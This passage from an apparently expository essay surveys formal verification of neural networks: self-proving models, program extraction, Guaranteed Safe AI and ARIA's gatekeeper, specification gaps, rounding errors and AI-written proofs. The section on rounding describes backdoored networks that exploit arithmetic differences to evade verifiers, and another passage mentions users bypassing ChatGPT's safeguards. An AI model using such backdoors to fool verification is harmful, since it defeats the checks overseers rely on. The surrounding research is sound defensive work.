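Another method checks one answer at a time. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) trains networks, called self-proving models, to give each answer together with evidence that a simple, trusted program can check.

Their experiment uses the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two others without a remainder. For 212 and 159 it is 53, and three short calculations prove it:

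212 = 4 × 53, 159 = 3 × 53, 212 − 159 = 53.

The first two show that 53 divides both numbers. The last shows that no larger number does, because anything that divides 212 and 159 also divides their difference, 53. In general, for inputs x and y, the network supplies an answer and two integers a and b, and the checker tests whether the answer divides both inputs and equals ax + by. Here a is 1 and b is −1.

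The checker rejects every wrong answer. If the network outputs 106, the checker rejects it because 106 does not divide 159. If the network outputs 1, the division test succeeds, but no integers a and b can make 212a + 159b equal 1, because the sum is always a multiple of 53.

In the general definition, the checker, or verifier, is an efficient randomised algorithm that may question the network over several rounds. It must have two properties. Completeness means that for every input, some prover can always get the verifier to accept the correct answer. Soundness means that

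for every input, every wrong answer and every prover, P(verifier accepts) ≤ s,

where s is a small number called the soundness error. For the greatest common divisor, s is zero.

Checking a matrix product shows how s can be above zero. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices A and B in the usual way takes a billion multiplications. To check a proposed product C, a verifier picks a random list r of zeros and ones and tests whether A(Br) equals Cr, which takes three million multiplications. If C is wrong, the test misses the error at most half the time. The chance that twenty independent tests all miss it is less than one in a million, and running them still takes far less work than computing the product.

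Soundness holds against every prover, including one with unlimited computing power that knows the verifier's code. So even an undetectable backdoor in the weights can't make the verifier accept a wrong answer. But the network's ability to prove its correct answers is guaranteed only on average. If the verifier accepts a share β of the network's answers on typical inputs, at least a share β − s of the answers are correct.

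Amit and colleagues trained a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters on pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and tested it on 1,000 new pairs.

| Training | Correct | Correct with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards for accepted proofs | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers and proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

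In the third row, the network produced its own proofs and learned only from those the verifier accepted. Training was slow, taking four million rounds. Amit and colleagues consider the now common practice of training language models on automatically checkable rewards to be an application of this method.

The intermediate steps in the last row come from Euclid's algorithm, which repeatedly divides and keeps the remainder. Dividing 212 by 159 leaves 53, and dividing 159 by 53 leaves no remainder, so 53 is their greatest common divisor. Training on only the first few steps also helped with pairs that need more steps, so the networks had learned more than how to repeat the steps they had seen.

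The drawback of this guarantee is that the verifier rejects some correct answers. With the best training method, about 2.6% of answers were correct but had no valid proof, compared with 38.5% with the simplest method. When the verifier rejects an answer, the user knows not to trust it but still needs another way to get a correct one.

The approach is useful only if checking takes less work than solving. Otherwise, as Amit and colleagues note, the verifier could do the task itself. The greatest common divisor barely meets this condition, because Euclid's algorithm needs at most 20 divisions for numbers of this size, so nobody needs a network for it. Factoring is a better example, because no one knows a fast way for ordinary computers to find the prime factors of a 600-digit number, but a laptop can check them almost instantly. In theory, interactive proofs exist for every yes-or-no problem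 that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, although the prover may need an impractically long time.

Most questions people ask language models have no precise specification, so no program can check the answers. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) notes that self-proving models need a hand-designed verifier and proof system, and it trains networks to act as verifiers instead. It acknowledges that Gross and colleagues' compact proofs give stronger guarantees, but says they don't yet scale to its own tasks. A person can also act as the verifier, but *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the classical theory assumes that the verifier carries out every check exactly, which people don't do. Amit and colleagues' self-proving models are also narrow, since each task requires its own network.

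### Replacing the network with a program

Some networks learn a task that a short program could do equally well. If someone can extract that program, they can verify it with the tools for ordinary software and discard the network. The extraction doesn't have to be reliable, because a wrong program will fail verification.

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) introduces MIPS, a method that automates the extraction. It works on recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry information forward in a few numbers called the hidden state.

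1. MIPS searches for the smallest network that gets a whole batch of test examples right.
2. It rewrites the weights in a simpler form that preserves what the network computes, and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. It looks for whole numbers or bits behind the hidden states. If a hidden state takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, for example, all the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so the values stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5.
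4. It tabulates how each state and input lead to the next state, searches for a short formula that fits the table, and writes it as Python code.

In a network that adds two binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, one for each combination of the current sum digit and the carry. The resulting program adds in columns, as people do. It takes the two input digits and the old carry, makes the new digit 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and carries a 1 if at least two are.

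The second step makes the program easier to read. When the task was to add the last five numbers in a list, the program produced without this step calculated with constants such as 190 and 480, while the one produced with it stored the last five numbers and added them.

MIPS produced a fully correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model of that time, solved 30 from examples alone, with three attempts per task. MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not, and neither solved 19. We can infer little about present language models from this comparison, and Michaud and colleagues write that their benchmark could never show that MIPS outperforms such models. The success rate also excludes every task that the recurrent networks did not learn perfectly.

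MIPS could not extract a program for finding the largest number so far or for adding in base 3. Michaud and colleagues identify two main causes of failure across the tasks. Sometimes the hidden states are nearly discrete, but noise puts a few wrong entries in the table, so no simple formula fits it. In other cases, such as finding the most frequent number, the network calculates with continuous quantities, so there are no discrete states to find.

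They verified only the binary adder, and not automatically. They translated it into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and wrote the necessary intermediate claims by hand. Dafny then confirmed that the program correctly adds all pairs of ten-bit numbers. A computer could have tested all of these pairs in seconds, since there are only about a million. But the proof states what is true after each digit, and the same kind of argument could cover numbers of any length, which is impossible to do by testing.

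Extraction only works for tasks that a program of manageable size can perform. The largest hidden state in these experiments had 81 numbers, and each task used lists of at most 20 items. For a task such as reading handwritten digits, a faithful program might be as long and hard to understand as the network. Where a short program exists, a programmer or an AI system that writes verified code could often write it directly. MIPS would be worth the effort mainly if networks learn algorithms that nobody knows yet, which Michaud and colleagues hope for but have not shown.

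### A framework for safety guarantees in general

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, combine these ideas in a proposal for powerful AI systems in general. Their guarantee covers the whole system, including hardware and software around the AI, and rests on three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world outside it;
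- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which provides a certificate, open to inspection, that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model.

In the braking example, the world model consists of the formulas for speed and distance, the specification requires that the car never reach the obstacle, and anyone who can check the calculation of 42 m can act as the verifier.

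The world model may be a set of models if nobody knows which one is right. If an engineer knows only that the brakes deliver between 2.5 and 5 m/s², a guarantee that holds for every model in the set requires 82 m. Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to cover all future effects that matter to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of including too much. They also want the specification to express how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. For example, it could limit the number of accidents of a given severity per year.

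In their framework, Dalrymple and colleagues accept three kinds of guarantee. The best is a proof that the system obeys the specification for all inputs. The second is a sound upper limit on the probability of a violation. For example, if the brakes fall short at most once in a million uses and the backup takes over ten times a year, the chance of a collision from this cause is at most one in 100,000 per year. Where neither is available, they accept an estimate of such a limit that approaches the correct value as the computation runs longer. This is much weaker, because the computation has to stop at some point, when the estimate may still be too low.

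Dalrymple and colleagues argue for this framework partly by pointing to the limits of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, they write, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A self-driving car may complete a million miles safely, but other drivers may become more aggressive as they get used to such cars, and the earlier miles would then be weak evidence of safety. They also compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of engineering later reduced the rate to below 0.4%. The comparison is a little too favorable to their framework, since bridge builders could draw on the laws of mechanics, while it is disputed whether anyone can write an adequate world model of human society.

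One of their examples also assumes that components fail independently. If two redundant components each fail at most once in a thousand uses, multiplying the rates gives a joint failure rate of at most one in a million. But components that share a design fault could fail together as often as once in a thousand uses.

### What became of ARIA's gatekeeper

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed this agenda with £59 million, according to its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*. David Dalrymple directed the programme at first. ARIA planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents, with guarantees like those for nuclear power and passenger aviation.

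The work had three parts. One group of teams would build a language and platform for world models, specifications and proof certificates. Other teams would use the gatekeeper in applications such as energy networks and clinical trials. A non-profit organisation would receive £18 million to develop the machine learning. ARIA funded up to five teams for three and a half months to prepare proposals for this last part, and its *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* scheduled the main project from early 2026 to the end of 2027.

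ARIA cancelled that project shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought ordinary AI development would soon provide many of the abilities the project was meant to create, and that ARIA would more likely than not have selected no team.

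ARIA then also dropped the second round of physical applications, though existing projects could finish, and made cybersecurity the focus. Nora Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became technical adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, a new programme thesis from May 2026, Ammann explains that ARIA made the changes because AI had progressed faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The £18 million went to the platform, which should now help many AI agents write formal models and proofs that people can audit. ARIA invited proposals until 1 July 2026 from teams that would build and verify security-critical components or attack them.

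The original idea survives in a smaller form. Ammann still wants to certify physical systems that consist of a main controller, a monitor and a backup, and to use AI to search for certificates that a small, trusted program can check. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration in late 2025 was a formally verified firewall for connections between critical facilities. Verified software has already withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter, in HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA.

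ARIA has published much less about its results than about its aims. The one project it described in detail in mid-2026 concerns supply chains for medicines. The team interviewed more than 80 professionals, built a library and mathematical models of supply processes, and was working with industrial partners. This is useful preparation, but ARIA did not report a deployed AI system with a quantitative safety guarantee. ARIA changed course because of the speed of AI progress and the politics of adoption, not because it had tried and failed to build the gatekeeper. The programme, which ends in 2027, has therefore not yet tested whether a gatekeeper can work.

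## Whether a proof about a network protects the system that uses it

Sceptics say that engineers would still be proving the wrong thing even if a proof about any network took seconds. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues object in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* that researchers verify models and not systems, although a system is safe only if all its components and their interactions are. A proof about a car's vision network does not cover the camera, the program that resizes the picture or the brakes. Advocates reply that partial proofs are already useful, because ruling out one cause of accidents is worth the effort even if others remain.

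Both sides can cite NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to search part of the landing system's design exhaustively for errors. They did not prove that the rover would land, and a broken transistor could still have destroyed it. By one estimate, software faults make up about a fifth of the risk in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave about four fifths of that risk.

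A proof can fail to protect a system because the formula it proves does not express what people want, because the world differs from the proof's model of it, or because the deployed program differs from the verified network.

### Rules that nobody can write down

In *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, NASA's Goodloe calls a specification "actionable" if it states precisely what a system must do, so that engineers can work out what counts as a fault. The ACAS Xu rules are actionable because engineers already knew how to build collision avoidance systems by conventional means.

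Nobody can write a formula for "this image shows a pedestrian". Goodloe asks how an engineer would specify a hummingbird with only many gigabytes of pictures. A vision network has to work only on pictures it might encounter in use, but Cordeiro and colleagues point out that this set usually has no precise mathematical definition either. Researchers therefore approximate it by small regions around the training images and settle for local robustness there. Goodloe suggests that robustness gets so much attention partly because it is one of the few actionable specifications available for such networks.

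This substitute can be too strict as well as too weak. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on a small network that classifies handwritten digits and obtained counterexamples for 695 images. They judged the network's new label reasonable in 79 cases, or 11% (the paper gives 12.86%, which does not match its counts). In one of these cases, the verifier had altered a 0 until it also looked like a 6, and the network labelled it a 6.

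One proposed rule is looser and accepts any label that at least three of nine other networks give to the original image. With this rule, α,β-CROWN could verify 307 images instead of 294. The rule relies on the other networks being right, but the manual check showed that they had misjudged 57 of the 695 counterexamples. Networks trained on similar pictures may also make the same mistakes.

Other researchers try to replace small pixel changes with changes that occur in practice. Kaulen and colleagues describe three such benchmarks:

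- In one, a generative network takes a digit and a short list of numbers and draws a slanted version of the digit. The verifier checks that a classifier reads every version correctly for all lists within a certain range. This assumes that the generator draws the digits as they would really look. A proof does not cover any slant that the generator never produces.
- MetaRoom uses a detailed three-dimensional scan of a room to calculate how a picture changes when the camera moves. It assumes that the scan is accurate. The movements are also tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre along one axis.
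- safeNLP deals with sentences, such as the many ways of asking a chatbot whether it is a robot. A language model turns each sentence and several rewordings into lists of 30 numbers, and the verifier checks the smallest box that contains them all. This assumes that every point in the box stands for a sentence with the same meaning. Some points may stand for no sentence at all, and a new rewording may land outside the box.

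These specifications come closer to what people care about, but each relies on something unproved, and two of them rely on another neural network.

Cordeiro and colleagues describe a related problem, the embedding gap. A programmer may encode "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1, but verifiers work with continuous ranges, so they usually check everything from 0 to 1. They may then find a counterexample at 0.97, which doesn't correspond to any answer a user could give. To extend a guarantee to the whole program, someone also has to prove that the property of the numbers implies a property of the objects they encode, and that this second property implies what the program is supposed to do. Vehicle, a specification language, automates part of this translation.

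Goodloe's answer to the specification gap is to build the systems for which people can write actionable specifications. When engineers cannot specify the learned component, they can sometimes use a monitor instead, but no monitor can check that a classifier has correctly recognised a Persian cat. Goodloe's advice is sound engineering, but it concedes much of the sceptics' case. As Goodloe acknowledges, the strongest reason to use machine learning in autonomous systems is perception, where conventional methods do not work and a large data set is the only specification. For perception, Goodloe places hope in topological data analysis, which looks for geometric features of a data set that a network should respect, but this is still basic research.

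### Proofs about a model of the world

An engineer who wants to rule out accidents, and not just wrong outputs, has to reason about a model of the world. Critics of Guaranteed Safe AI, the framework built on such models, doubt that anyone can make them good enough. They argue that a proof works on symbols according to fixed rules, and that nobody has a complete set of rules for biology or human behaviour. Companies have spent heavily on self-driving cars, but no car comes with a proof that it will not crash.

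Complete rules would not be enough either, because a prediction also needs the starting conditions. Predicting exactly what a new virus does to people would mean simulating a human body for years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes of the life of one very simple cell. In 2024, a team at Google published a 1.4-petabyte map of a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole.

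Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of this in a footnote. Whether a molecule is toxic to humans depends on facts about human cells that people have to infer from data, because they do not follow from physics. But they argue that an incomplete model is enough if it has the detail that the specification requires and errs on the side of caution. To show that a DNA synthesiser never produces a pathogen on a given list, an engineer has to prove that the machine compares every order with the list and refuses a match, which does not require simulating a human body. The proof does not cover dangerous sequences that are missing from the list, and biologists would have to find those by other means.

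Dalrymple and colleagues treat people the same way. The model can specify a set of actions a person might take, without predicting which one they will choose, and the verifier then has to show that the system is safe for every action in the set.

A guarantee that covers sudden movements by pedestrians can require a car to drive very slowly. Suppose a car can brake at 5 m/s² and a pedestrian stands 2 m from its lane. In a model where she can run in any direction at up to 3 m/s, she can reach the lane in two thirds of a second. Even if the car starts braking the moment she moves, it is guaranteed to stop by then only if it was travelling at no more than 3.3 m/s, or 12 km/h. Few people would buy a car that slowed to this speed near every pedestrian. To allow higher speeds, the engineer has to assume that pedestrians rarely jump into the road, and the guarantee then depends on that assumption.

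Dalrymple and colleagues also want guarantees to allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a system that provably obeys the rule in the model will obey it in reality for n steps with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

A car that makes ten decisions a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour. For a 99.9% chance that the guarantee holds for that hour, ε must be below about one in 36 million. By the rule of 3/n from the section on probability, confirming this by observation takes about 108 million steps, or 3,000 hours of driving, without an error in the model. The proof therefore moves the need for testing from the network to the model. This can still help, because the engineer can retrain the network without repeating the tests, provided that the new network does not take the car into situations the tests never covered.

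Two of their other replies are less convincing. They argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably would itself show that accurate world models are possible. But a planner needs only one plan that works and can adjust it along the way, while a guarantee has to cover everything that could go wrong. They also argue that any approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. This is true and helps outsiders find mistakes, but the assumptions can still be false.

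The conservative approach works best for physical systems with a few measurable quantities, such as the distance to an obstacle. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves say that a robust specification for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice would require a very detailed world model. The critics are right about such cases, which include many of the dangers that people fear most from AI.

### Proofs with real numbers, machines that round

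Most verifiers treat a network as a formula over real numbers, but computers round. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers around 100,000,000 are 8 apart, so adding 1 has no effect and

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0.

In a different order, 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1, the result is 1. Call the first calculation s and add one term to the small network from the first section:

z = ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x) + ReLU(1 − s).

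With real numbers, s is 1, the new term is 0, and a verifier correctly proves that z never exceeds 0.6. On a 32-bit machine that calculates s in the order shown, s is 0, the new term is 1, and z reaches 1.5.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built backdoored networks that exploit differences in precision and the order of operations. These networks behave well in theory but change their behaviour on a particular kind of machine. Every verifier tested in the paper failed to bound what the deployed networks did. More exact arithmetic inside the verifier does not help, because the verifier would still be analysing the theoretical network. To build such a backdoor, an attacker needs to know something about the machine that will run the network.

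The problem is much smaller without an attacker. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) examines a formally verified certifier that calculated without rounding. For three ordinary image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only for changes with a Euclidean length between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. He also searched for counterexamples at the usual sizes, such as 0.3 for handwritten digits, and found none for any certified test image.

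Murray then added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and cancelled the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing. The 32-bit network still classified 98.33% of the digits correctly, down from 98.40%, and the certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, Murray found a permitted change that switched the label. After making similar changes to a classifier for CIFAR-10 photographs, he refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%.

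His remedy adds one term to the margin test for networks with a known Lipschitz constant. If L limits how fast the margin M can change, the usual test for changes of length up to ε is M > Lε. In outline, the new one is

M > Lε + D,

where D is an upper limit on the combined rounding error at the image itself and at any image within ε of it. The limit has to be separate because rounding can shift an output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so no value of L covers it. The stricter test takes milliseconds per image and cost little provable accuracy, except on CIFAR-10, where more precise measurements before deployment recovered most of the loss. It covers only fully connected networks so far. Murray checked the theory with the proof assistant Rocq, but the program that applies it is unverified.

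Rounding also affected VNN-COMP 2025. The organisers found inputs that violated a rule on one machine but not on another, so they scored the results twice, once strictly and once with a tolerance of 0.000001 when checking counterexamples. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the tolerance raised the number of results marked as incorrect or lacking a counterexample from 5 to 17 for NeuralSAT and from 2 to 20 for CORA. The number of rules credited as proved fell by the same amounts, 12 and 18, so the tolerance apparently caused some proofs to be marked as errors. α,β-CROWN kept all 1,493 of its proofs. Wu (2025), in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, told participants that the change only swapped fifth and sixth place in the ranking.

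The tools may have reasoned correctly in these cases, because a rule that holds or fails by less than a millionth can be true on one machine and false on another. An engineer can avoid the problem by proving a slightly stronger rule, such as z ≤ 0.599 instead of z ≤ 0.6, provided that a known limit on the rounding error, such as D, is smaller than the difference.

Cordeiro and colleagues list other ways the deployed network can differ from the verified one. Graphics cards add numbers in parallel, so the order can vary between runs, and ONNX, the file format that verifiers read, does not record any order. The ONNX documentation describes convolution, a basic operation in image networks, in one sentence without a formula. Networks that calculate with whole numbers avoid many of these problems because the order of additions doesn't affect the result, but they need different verifiers.

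### Checking the verifier

A verifier is a large program and can contain bugs. To help find them, the α,β-CROWN team contributed a benchmark called SoundnessBench to VNN-COMP 2025. Every rule in it is false, but the counterexamples are hard to find with the usual attacks. A tool that reports a proof of one of these rules almost certainly has a bug. Edoardo Manino's logic puzzles encoded as networks can also be used to check verifiers, because their answers are known in advance. Passing such benchmarks does not show that a verifier is free of bugs.

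Some verifiers go further and produce a proof that a much simpler program can check. In the small network without the extra term, take the case where x is at most 0. The second neuron is off, and the triangle relaxation says that the first neuron's output d satisfies

d − 0.5x ≤ 0.5.

Following the proof, the checker multiplies x ≤ 0 by 0.5 and adds it to this line. The result is d ≤ 0.5, which contradicts the claim that z could exceed 0.6. The checker only has to multiply, add and compare once for each case, and make sure that no case is missing. The check does not depend on how the verifier found the numbers or chose the cases.

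Marabou can produce such proofs. Its own checker uses rounded arithmetic, which leaves some doubt, so researchers wrote another in Imandra, a language that supports exact arithmetic and lets them prove the checker correct. Cordeiro and colleagues report that exact arithmetic makes this checker slower. Long searches also produce long proofs, because every case needs its own list of numbers. Kaulen and colleagues name mandatory proofs as a long-term goal for VNN-COMP. With such proofs, users would not need to trust the verifier, but a checked proof about real numbers still does not establish what the deployed network does.

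### What aviation authorities can use as evidence

Civil aviation already has strict rules for ordinary software. Engineers must trace each part of the program to a requirement. For the most critical software, the DO-178C guidelines also require tests that make every decision in the code, and every condition within a decision, take each possible outcome. Goodloe notes that authorities increasingly give credit for formal methods as well.

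Neural networks fit these rules badly. No single weight traces back to a requirement. Test coverage is easy to reach but is weak evidence, because a modest number of tests can activate every neuron while trying only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of active and inactive neurons. When Goodloe wrote, around 2022, civil aviation had no regulatory guidance for such components. In April 2023, the European aviation regulator EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published a technical report on formal methods for "learning assurance", so at least one authority has considered proofs as evidence. The report does not set rules, however, and the industry's own standard is still unfinished.

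A proof that a network obeys an actionable specification is close to what the existing process requires, since it links a requirement to the behaviour of the finished component. A robustness proof is harder to use because it shows only that the network's answer is stable near certain pictures, while an authority wants to know whether the system detects runways.

### How to settle it

The dispute is largely about what share of real systems' failures a proof would have prevented. Investigators could measure this share if engineers wrote down every rule they could state and prove before a system went into use. Investigators would later sort each failure by its cause: the network broke one of these rules, nobody had been able to state the relevant rule, the world model was wrong, or the deployed program differed from the verified network. Engineers would have to write the rules in advance because,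 after an accident, it is easy to think of a rule that would have prevented it.

A company could then test the effect directly by running two fleets of warehouse robots that are identical except that one uses networks with proofs. If proofs prevent a fifth of all failures, the fleet with proofs would have about 320 failures for every 400 in the other. Chance alone typically produces a difference of about 27 between counts of this size, so a gap of 80 would be clear evidence of an effect. A company can tolerate this many failures when each one is a dropped box. For aircraft, researchers would have to count minor faults and near misses instead.

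## Whether AI-written proofs change the cost

*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) attributes the rarity of verified software in everyday engineering more to the manual labour of writing proofs than to any limitation of the theory. AI systems can now do much of this work. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, Hickey (2026) describes his own project, in which one researcher with consumer AI subscriptions directed a small group of agents for five weeks. The work ran from application code down to a processor design, and no person reviewed any of the proofs. He concludes that machine verification has become economical. Optimists expect AI to remove the proof-writing bottleneck for neural networks as well.

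Sceptics expect AI-written proofs to remove only part of the bottleneck. A verifier such as α,β-CROWN already produces its proofs without human labour, and it fails when a proof needs too many cases. To help there, an AI system would have to find a much shorter proof, and some networks may not have one.

### What AI systems can prove in late 2026

A proof assistant such as Lean checks that every step of a proof follows from definitions and a few axioms by fixed rules of logic, but not whether the theorem means what its author intended.

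In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and most results each took about three hours of computation. Nobody has independently verified the collection. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Lean would reject a proof broken by a sign error, so such errors should mostly affect the results without a Lean version.

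Finding these proofs can be cheap. Solving ten open problems cost roughly $2,000 in total, according to an earlier OpenAI announcement that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. The announcement credits the model with the Lean versions, but OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that staff helped with them.

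In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave nine language models formal specifications for software and asked them to write programs, with proofs that the programs met the specifications. For most tasks, the models had five attempts.

| Language | Best single model | At least one of the nine |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 26.8% |

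Dafny and Verus pass many proof steps to an automatic solver, whereas in Lean the model has to choose the steps. The Lean figure is out of date. On Verina, a set of 189 Lean tasks within the benchmark, the best model solved 15.3% in 2025. *P³* (2026) reports 68.8% on Verina for Claude Opus 4.7, and 74.6% when the agent planned the program and the proof together. Better models are not the only reason for the gain, because the newer agents could also use Lean's tools while they worked.

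Most of these tasks take under 100 lines of code. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 43 whole software repositories with 2,705 specifications. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, proved 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 repositories in the 90 minutes allowed. Ten repositories were not completed by any agent. The unproved specifications usually depended on a few shared invariants (facts that stay true throughout a program's run) that the agent had not found. Newer models may do better.

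AI agents also helped verify xv6, an operating system kernel of 6,657 lines that MIT uses for teaching, as Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) describe in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*. The proof shows, for example, that if a user types "echo hello world" and no error occurs, the machine can output only "hello world". It has about 1.6 million lines in the proof assistant Rocq, or 240 for each line of the kernel. The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6 and took 102 days, an average of nearly 16,000 lines of proof a day, far more than two people could write by hand. But the researchers designed the framework and the main specifications, and their prompts came to about three times the length of the paper.

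### Finding a proof and the length of the shortest one

Proofs take work to find, write down and check. AI can reduce the work of finding them. But the work of checking a proof depends on its length, and neither a human nor an AI can write a proof shorter than the shortest one that exists.

Complexity theory gives a reason to expect that some of these shortest proofs are very long. If a network is not robust, a single counterexample proves it, and a computer can check the counterexample by running the network. Claims that have short, easily checked evidence like this whenever they are true form the class NP. No single input can prove that a network is robust on every input in the set, although one can refute it. Claims that have short, easily checked refutations whenever they are false form the class coNP. If every true claim in coNP also had short, easily checked evidence, NP and coNP would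 be equal, which few computer scientists believe.

We can use the network F from the section on compute to show that robustness is among the hardest claims in coNP. For inputs between 0 and 1, F is zero at assignments that satisfy the formula it encodes and positive everywhere else. We can turn F into a classifier that outputs "A" when F is positive and "B" otherwise. In the example with two variables, F is 1.5 at the centre of the square, where both inputs are 0.5, so the output there is "A". The points within 0.5 of the centre in each coordinate make up the whole square, so the classifier is locally robust at the centre, with δ = 0.5, exactly when the formula has no solution.

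If every robust network had a short proof of its robustness, every formula without a solution would also have a short proof, and NP would equal coNP. A proof is short here if its length grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow showed in 1979 that the argument applies to every proof system whose proofs a computer can check quickly, which includes the formal systems behind proof assistants. So unless NP equals coNP, some robust networks have no short proof for anyone to find.

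Optimists can reply, as supporters of scaling do to the NP-completeness theorem, that useful networks may not be among those cases. LipNeXt, for example, is large, but its robustness proof is only a few lines long because its developers built a Lipschitz bound into the network.

Proof length also depends on which kinds of reasoning a proof may use. If eleven letters go into ten pigeonholes, some hole gets at least two letters, and counting proves this in one line. The claim can also be written as a logical formula, with one variable for each pair of letter and hole. Clause-learning SAT solvers rely on a form of reasoning called resolution, and Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution proofs of such formulas grow exponentially with the number of holes. Lean can check the counting argument. Branch and bound is similarly restricted to case splits and linear bounds. An AI system that found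 another reason why a network obeys its rule might therefore replace an enormous case tree with a short proof. The compact proofs about small transformers did this on a tiny scale.

However, this works only if such a reason exists. Programmers write each part of a kernel for a purpose, and a proof can follow those purposes function by function. Nobody chose a trained network's weights this way, and the compact proofs gave loose bounds where the weights had no pattern to exploit. The xv6 proof is therefore strong evidence that AI can lower the cost of verifying software, but much weaker evidence that it can do the same for networks.

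### Where AI labour could help

AI agents could shorten proofs most directly by finding structure inside networks. They could try many more ideas for compact proofs than people can, and a wrong idea would only give a poor bound. But the results of Ye and colleagues suggest this will be difficult, because the main weakness of the agents in their study was finding the shared facts on which many proofs depend.

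AI systems could also design better verification algorithms. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) describes language models that search for improvements to a model checker, a program that verifies circuit designs. The improved checker runs without a language model. For neural networks, the closest example is Vibecheck, a verifier that two researchers built with an AI coding assistant. It finished a close second to α,β-CROWN in VNN-COMP 2026. AI assistance can therefore help a small team build a competitive tool, but the result does not show that the tool avoids the growth in the number of cases.

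The gains are most certain for ordinary code around the network, such as monitors, backup controllers and proof checkers. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), agents wrote 44,653 lines for the proof assistant Isabelle and 87,245 lines of Rust to build verified programs that check the answers of automated solvers. Neural network verifiers need the same kind of checker. Agents can also draft specifications, but someone still has to decide whether a draft describes the intended behavior.

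### Networks inside a proof assistant

Before Lean can check a proof about a network, someone has to define the network in Lean. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) provides a library for this. It uses the same definition to train, run and verify a network, which addresses the problem that the verified network can differ from the deployed one. Other programs can search for bounds, which Lean then checks. AI systems could build on *TorchLean* to write proofs about networks, but the paper does not measure how well they can do this.

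The networks with checked guarantees are small. The 30 test problems were in the style of VNN-COMP and used fully connected networks that classify handwritten digits. The checks in Lean proved none of them with intervals and six with linear bounds. A separate GPU program found bounds good enough for 13, but those problems count as proved only after Lean has checked the bounds. The checks also used Lean's fast built-in arithmetic, whose rounding cannot be analyzed in Lean's logic.

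In another example, Lean certified a linear classifier with 64 inputs and ten outputs (650 parameters) as robust on 318 of 360 test images. The classifier has no ReLUs, so the proofs need no case splits. George and colleagues also refined a controller of width 100 using an exact model of 32-bit arithmetic. This took 1,212 seconds, compared with 0.015 seconds for the equivalent step in ordinary Python, though the two runs gave different results.

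*TorchLean* can also run GPT-style models and prove that different ways of calculating attention agree, but these proofs do not establish limits on what a model outputs. *Formalized Hopfield Networks and Boltzmann Machines* (2025) covers two older kinds of network. As of October 2026, there is no well-known machine-checked proof about the behaviour of a large trained network.

### Correct proofs of the wrong theorem

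An AI system can prove a theorem that does not mean what its users think it means. For example, the aircraft rule from the first section applies when an intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away. If someone swaps the two limits, the rule applies only when the distance is at least 1,800 feet and at most 1,500 feet. No input meets this condition, so every network satisfies the rule, and Lean will accept a trivial proof.

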